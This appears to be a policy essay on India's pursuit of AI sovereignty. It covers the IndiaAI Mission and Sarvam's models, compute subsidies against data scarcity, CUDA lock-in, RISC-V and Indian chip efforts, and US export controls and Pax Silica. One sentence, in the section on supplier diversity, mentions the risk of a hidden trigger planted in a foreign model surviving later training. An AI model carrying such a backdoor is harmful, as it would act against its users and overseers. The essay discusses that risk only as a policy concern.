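By the end of April 2025 the Mission had received 506 proposals for foundation models, and it eventually selected 12 organisations. Of these, Sarvam has produced the most. During the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, the Press Information Bureau published an account of Sarvam's models. It lists a text-to-speech model in 11 Indian languages, a speech-recognition model for all 22 languages in the constitution's official schedule, and a model that reads documents, including handwriting. NeuronFeed, a less reliable source, reports that Sarvam has also built language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger is somewhat smaller than the 120-billion-parameter model the government had ordered.

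BharatGen, a government-backed consortium led from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, started with a smaller model, Param-1, which handles Hindi and English and has about 2.9 billion parameters. Outlook Business reported Param-1's release before the Mission announced the second group of funded model builders, so the model is not evidence of what that funding achieved.

The official account of Sarvam's products reports over 100 million conversations and returns of up to ten times a customer's investment, but its references for the products are Sarvam's own web pages, and it includes no independent test results. The account is good evidence that Sarvam has working products in many languages, but it does not show whether they are better than foreign models at the same tasks, which a ministry choosing between them would need to know.

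The Press Information Bureau calls all this, including the computing infrastructure, a "full-stack sovereign AI ecosystem". The infrastructure is sovereign in where the computers are and who runs them, but the H100s are American designs made in Taiwan. In a project with the authority behind Aadhaar, India's national identity system, Sarvam's software is to run on the authority's own premises, which keeps the data under Indian control.

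Reddy and colleagues, writing about sovereign computing, worried that a foreign government might force a cloud company to hand over Indian data and that a foreign supplier might stop selling chips. Renting Nvidia GPUs from Yotta greatly reduces the first risk but hardly reduces the second. Under the Centre for Society and Policy's looser definition, a country has sovereign capability if it has reliable, affordable access to AI infrastructure and growing domestic capacity. The Mission can meet that standard without an Indian chip, but only while foreign companies keep supplying the hardware.

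### Chips or data

The government argues that Indian models will serve languages and public services that foreign companies neglect, and reduce reliance on foreign systems. Reddy and colleagues also argued that AI has military uses and that losing access to it would leave India vulnerable. None of these goals requires a model as large as the best American ones.

Critics say the Mission neglects data. Bharath Reddy, writing without Sahu, calculated that compute subsidies account for more than 40% of the Mission's funding. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) uses that figure to argue that the state is subsidising the one input that gets cheaper by itself, while text and speech data in Indian languages remain scarce. Subbarao also told Singh that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a shortage of Indian-language text.

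The argument about prices is only half right. A researcher with a project this year can't wait for chips to get cheaper. Sahdev's complaint that India is buying hardware that will soon be obsolete doesn't fit a scheme that subsidises rent, though it would apply better to five-year purchases. The argument about data is stronger. Reddy and colleagues had already suggested using the archives of the state broadcasters Doordarshan and All India Radio, which hold decades of material in many languages. While so many of the subsidised GPUs lack users, the next few hundred crore would probably be better spent on preparing those archives for training than on another round of chips.

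## Dependence on the United States, China and open hardware

Sahu and Rao expected India to get American chips, but on security and foreign-policy conditions that would lead Indian companies to build around American hardware and software. Switching later to another supplier, such as China's Huawei, would then be "costly and impractical". Sahu and Rao conclude that India should prepare a third option for the long term, open hardware based on standards such as RISC-V.

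They state that conclusion in one sentence. Sahu and Rijesh Panicker made the fuller case in an article 13 months earlier, before the American rule existed.

### How buyers get locked in

The rule would have added to the lock-in by requiring approved companies to end their dependence on advanced Chinese chips. But CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, creates a stronger lock-in, and it affects buyers regardless of how they got the chips.

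A developer usually writes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which reduces common operations to a few lines of code. On an Nvidia chip, the framework passes the work to CUDA libraries, whose routines Nvidia has tuned for its hardware. If those routines are too slow, engineers write their own in CUDA. A company that changes chips has to replace the libraries, rewrite the custom routines, and check that the model still gives the same answers and runs fast enough.

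Kotasthane (2026), in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, an issue brief for the Takshashila Institution, adds that the lock-in extends to people. Indian engineers know CUDA well, which makes their skills useful to employers anywhere but also makes Nvidia the safe choice for Indian companies that need programmers. Kotasthane writes that India has ample access to the CUDA system but owns very little of it.

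The repeal in May 2025 changed none of this and came with a new obstacle to buying from Huawei. The US government said Huawei had made its Ascend AI chips in breach of American export controls, and warned companies at home and abroad that using them without its permission could bring criminal penalties. The Takshashila Institution's article on the repeal puts the Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, so on paper a buyer would need six to eight of them to match one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, plus the electricity to run them. Kotasthane argues that China can make up for weak chips with plentiful power, but that India can't. He also rules out Huawei's chips on security grounds, since India has already kept the company out of its 5G networks.

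Sahu and Rao were therefore right that switching would be expensive, but Huawei is a poor example of what India stands to lose, because India was unlikely to buy from it anyway. The lock-in matters more for AMD, Google and other American rivals of Nvidia. It would also hurt an Indian chip, which would reach the market with almost no software written for it.

### The case for RISC-V

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor understands, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Software reaches the chip as a sequence of these commands, so a program prepared for one instruction set doesn't run directly on a chip built for another. Intel's x86 and Arm's instruction set are proprietary, unlike RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. LexisNexis explains that RISC-V designers can start from a small standard core and add features for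 a particular job.

In *A Potential Strategy to Navigate a Fractured RISC-V Ecosystem*, Sahu and Panicker (2023) saw the RISC-V standard as India's chance to design processors without paying licence fees or depending on a foreign owner. Chinese companies had seen the same chance after earlier American sanctions, which was why Washington took an interest. *Risc-V group warns against US restrictions* (Nellis, 2023) reported that in October 2023 a growing group of US lawmakers was asking for export controls on RISC-V. The chief executive of RISC-V International, the non-profit that manages the standard, replied that restrictions would slow the development of better chips everywhere.

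RISC-V International moved its headquarters to Switzerland to show that it was neutral, but China and the United States both still have a stake in it through its members. *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 12 Chinese and 9 American organisations among RISC-V International's 24 premier members.

Sahu and Panicker thought it unclear how anyone could control a published standard, but they saw ways the US could do so indirectly. It could limit what American members such as Google and Nvidia contribute, restrict the patents behind particular extensions, or cut off the factory technology needed to make the chips. They feared the likely result was two versions of RISC-V, one for America's partners and one led by China. Indian chips might then not work with half the world's software, and India's young chip industry would lose export markets.

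They advised India to do four things:

- spend more on its own RISC-V research, such as the Shakti processor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, and encourage private investment
- find more partners, in Europe, Japan and South Korea, while also working with the US through the Quad
- use its voice in RISC-V International to keep the standard open, on the argument that it resembles the protocols of the internet and that controls belong at the level of factories and patents
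- prepare to comply with American export controls

The last item is a significant concession, because American export controls still apply when someone re-exports American technology. An Indian company that designs RISC-V chips with American tools or partners may therefore still need American permission. Sahu and Panicker describe compliance as a way to avoid "falling foul of international law", but these controls are American law applied abroad.

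### What an open standard leaves out

The 2023 article is about processors in general and does not mention AI chips. Sahu and Rao later applied the idea to AI without explaining how a country gets from an open instruction set to a working substitute for an Nvidia GPU.

RISC-V specifies which commands a chip must obey, but most of the work is in designing the circuits that do thousands of multiplications at once, the connections to fast memory and the links between chips. India has the engineers for this, and nearly all of the 25 largest companies that design chips without making them have a centre there, according to Kotasthane. But their foreign employers own most of the designs. When the government announced its subsidy for chip design, it estimated the combined revenue of India's own design companies at less than Rs 150 crore a year, well below its later support for Sarvam alone.

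A new accelerator would also need its own software libraries before most developers would consider it, however open its instruction set.

In the Takshashila Institution's *The Imperative of Open-sourcing Chip Manufacturing Processes*, Sahu and Kotasthane explained that a chip designer needs a factory's process kit, the files and rules that describe what its machines can reliably make. Factories release these kits only under strict secrecy agreements and for high fees. A chip with an open instruction set therefore still needs a closed kit to be manufactured.

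One of the few open kits came from SkyWater, an American factory, which released it with Google in 2020, but it is for a 130-nanometre process. Smaller numbers mean more advanced processes, and TSMC's customers are now at 3 nanometres and below. Sahu and Kotasthane estimate that designing a chip from scratch costs $25 million to $30 million even at 65 nanometres. They wanted Indian research facilities to publish their kits and a state-owned laboratory to make chips for students and startups. That would be a good way to train designers and test ideas cheaply, but it would not produce a rival to the H100.

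### India's own chips

The government launched its Digital India RISC-V programme in April 2022, aiming to produce industry-grade chips by December 2023 (Swarajya, 2022). Its main products are IIT Madras's Shakti processors and the VEGA series from C-DAC, the state's centre for advanced computing. It also includes a newer processor, DHRUV64. Indian startups have taken up RISC-V too, but for chips that go inside connected devices and other equipment, according to Razdan's *India Paves Dual RISC-V Tracks with C-DAC and Startup Silicon* (2025). These products are useful, but none of them can train a large model.

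C-DAC is also working on a GPU based on RISC-V. Its head, Vivek Kanneja, said on a panel in February 2026 that he expected it around 2029-30 (dig.watch, *Fireside Chat Intel Tata Electronics CDAC & Asia Group*, 2026). The IT minister had spoken in 2025 of an Indian GPU by 2029, so the official date has held or slipped by about a year. The panel's moderator came from The Asia Group, where Sahu now works.

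Kanneja said India should import chips for now and keep control of the software, models and applications that run on them, because it has neither advanced factories nor GPU designs of its own. India's first commercial chip factory is still under construction, along with eight plants for packaging and testing. Mittal (2026), in *The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation*, adds that India is aiming at older types of chip for cars, aerospace and consumer electronics. Unless C-DAC settles for an older process, a foreign factory will almost certainly have to make its GPU.

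Sahu and Rao said "long term", so a date of 2030 does not contradict them. But open hardware offers India very little protection against American pressure in this decade.

### More suppliers, closer alignment or self-reliance

Kotasthane shares Sahu's fear of relying on a single supplier but looks for a remedy mainly in software. He follows Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in dividing AI into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. India is strong in applications and has many chip designers, but it imports most of its hardware and models, and its data centres have only about 1.5 gigawatts of total capacity. Since it can't build all five layers itself, its best protection is a choice of suppliers in each.

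India has the most choice in models. Anyone can download an open Chinese model such as DeepSeek and run it on American chips, without buying anything from Huawei. Kotasthane therefore argues that India gains from several competing AI ecosystems, including China's, and should refuse to join any effort to restrict open models. He is also wary of endorsing American chip controls on China, because if they succeeded, India would be left with one supplier that had little reason to offer good terms. He makes an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, where a hidden trigger planted in a foreign model might survive later training.

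He wants the IndiaAI Mission to reduce dependence on CUDA by funding open-source middleware, software that sits between PyTorch and the chip and adapts one program to different makers' hardware. Projects such as Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime already do some of this. The five-author document that Sahu signed had suggested a similar idea. Middleware is a better first step than a new chip because it costs far less, helps users of AMD and Google chips immediately, and would give an Indian GPU some software to run when it arrives.

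A weak point in Kotasthane's plan is its reliance on Chinese companies, which can stop publishing their models whenever they like. Open models also need chips, and he has no substitute for American suppliers. He is less careful than Sahu and Rao about the old rule, writing that it would have capped India's imports at 50,000 H100-equivalents. They had corrected that misreading at the same institution more than a year earlier.

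Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability*, an article on defence cooperation between the United States and India, presents software that runs on any chip as a danger. The two countries plan to develop maritime drones, submarine tracking and cyber defences together, and the article warns that these systems may not work with each other if Indian companies design their software to avoid American hardware. It mostly blames Washington. BIS, the US export-control office, has lost a fifth of its staff in a year, decides licences case by case without published criteria, and takes months over approvals that used to take weeks. The article recommends faster and clearer licensing so that Indian companies have less reason to avoid American hardware.

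The article's complaint about licensing is convincing, but its technical warning is much less so. Software that runs on many chips also runs on Nvidia's, and drones can exchange data in an agreed format regardless of who made their processors. The article also describes Indian firms as "starving for compute access", which is hard to reconcile with the Mission's idle GPUs.

Mittal, an analyst at Carnegie India, makes a more practical case for alignment, proposing that the two governments hold regular meetings on export licensing and consider clearing trusted buyers in advance. Sahu and Rao wanted India to seek something similar under the old rule. Licences to bring in technology for a demonstration seem to take longer for Indian companies going to the US than for American companies going to India, and Mittal attributes this to delays on the Indian side. American participants in recent talks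 have also worried that India could become a "second China" that acquires technology and then competes with its suppliers. If that worry spreads, agreement on foreign policy may not be enough to secure access.

The case for self-reliance grew stronger in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline. PSU Watch reported in *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant* that Abhay Karandikar, a member of the Indian government's policy body NITI Aayog, said this showed that India would have to become self-reliant in technology. He admitted that India had no chips or platforms of its own but thought it was catching up.

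The Commerce Department lifted the controls within the month, on 30 June, after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that access would start to return the next day. Karandikar still had a point, since a foreign government had cut off a service overnight, which it can't easily do to chips already running in an Indian data centre. But an Indian GPU would not have restored access to Fable 5, while a company that had downloaded an open model could have kept working. The episode therefore supports Kotasthane's advice on models more than Sahu's on hardware.

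Others define self-reliance more modestly. Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* defines sovereignty as the ability to act independently, which does not require making everything at home. It suggests that India become good enough at some part of the supply chain that other countries would hesitate to act against it. Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, similarly wants India to ask what the world needs from it. Chip design is the obvious candidate, though much of the bargaining power it provides now belongs to the foreign companies that employ the designers.

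### Has access followed alignment?

India moved closer to the United States in February 2026, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads it, told the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default" and that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Sahu's argument implies that dependence on American systems could give the United States similar leverage over India.

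By mid-2026 Pax Silica had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which defends the group against critics who call it non-binding and unfocused. In June, Washington described India as a potential "comprehensive partner", according to IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). On 15 November India and nine other countries, including the US, Japan and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and promised to protect them together.

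None of this guarantees India any chips. According to Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), the declaration grants no automatic access to controlled technology and does not name China. Kotasthane had already warned that membership in Pax Silica did not promise particular volumes or prices, and he wanted India to negotiate for both.

Some events fit Sahu and Rao's expectation that access to chips would depend on alignment with the United States. The Gulf states got their chips through agreements with Washington, and India escaped the licensing checks of November 2026. But Singapore did not escape them, despite signing the San Francisco Declaration that same month, so membership can't fully explain India's better treatment.

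Other events fit badly with Sahu and Rao's view that India would have to earn access to American chips through loyalty. The repeal of May 2025 freed India from the chip limits without new assurances from New Delhi. In January 2026 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than it had previously been allowed to offer China, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% surcharge paid to the US government. America's main rival could thus pay for access, although by February Washington had approved only a small number of chips. The June order on Anthropic's models was aimed at foreign nationals in general, even though India had joined Pax Silica four months earlier.

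Alignment with the United States probably still helps a buyer who wants a very large shipment, as it did in the Gulf. It has done much less to protect buyers from sudden policy changes, which are hard on Indian companies that have to plan data centres years ahead.
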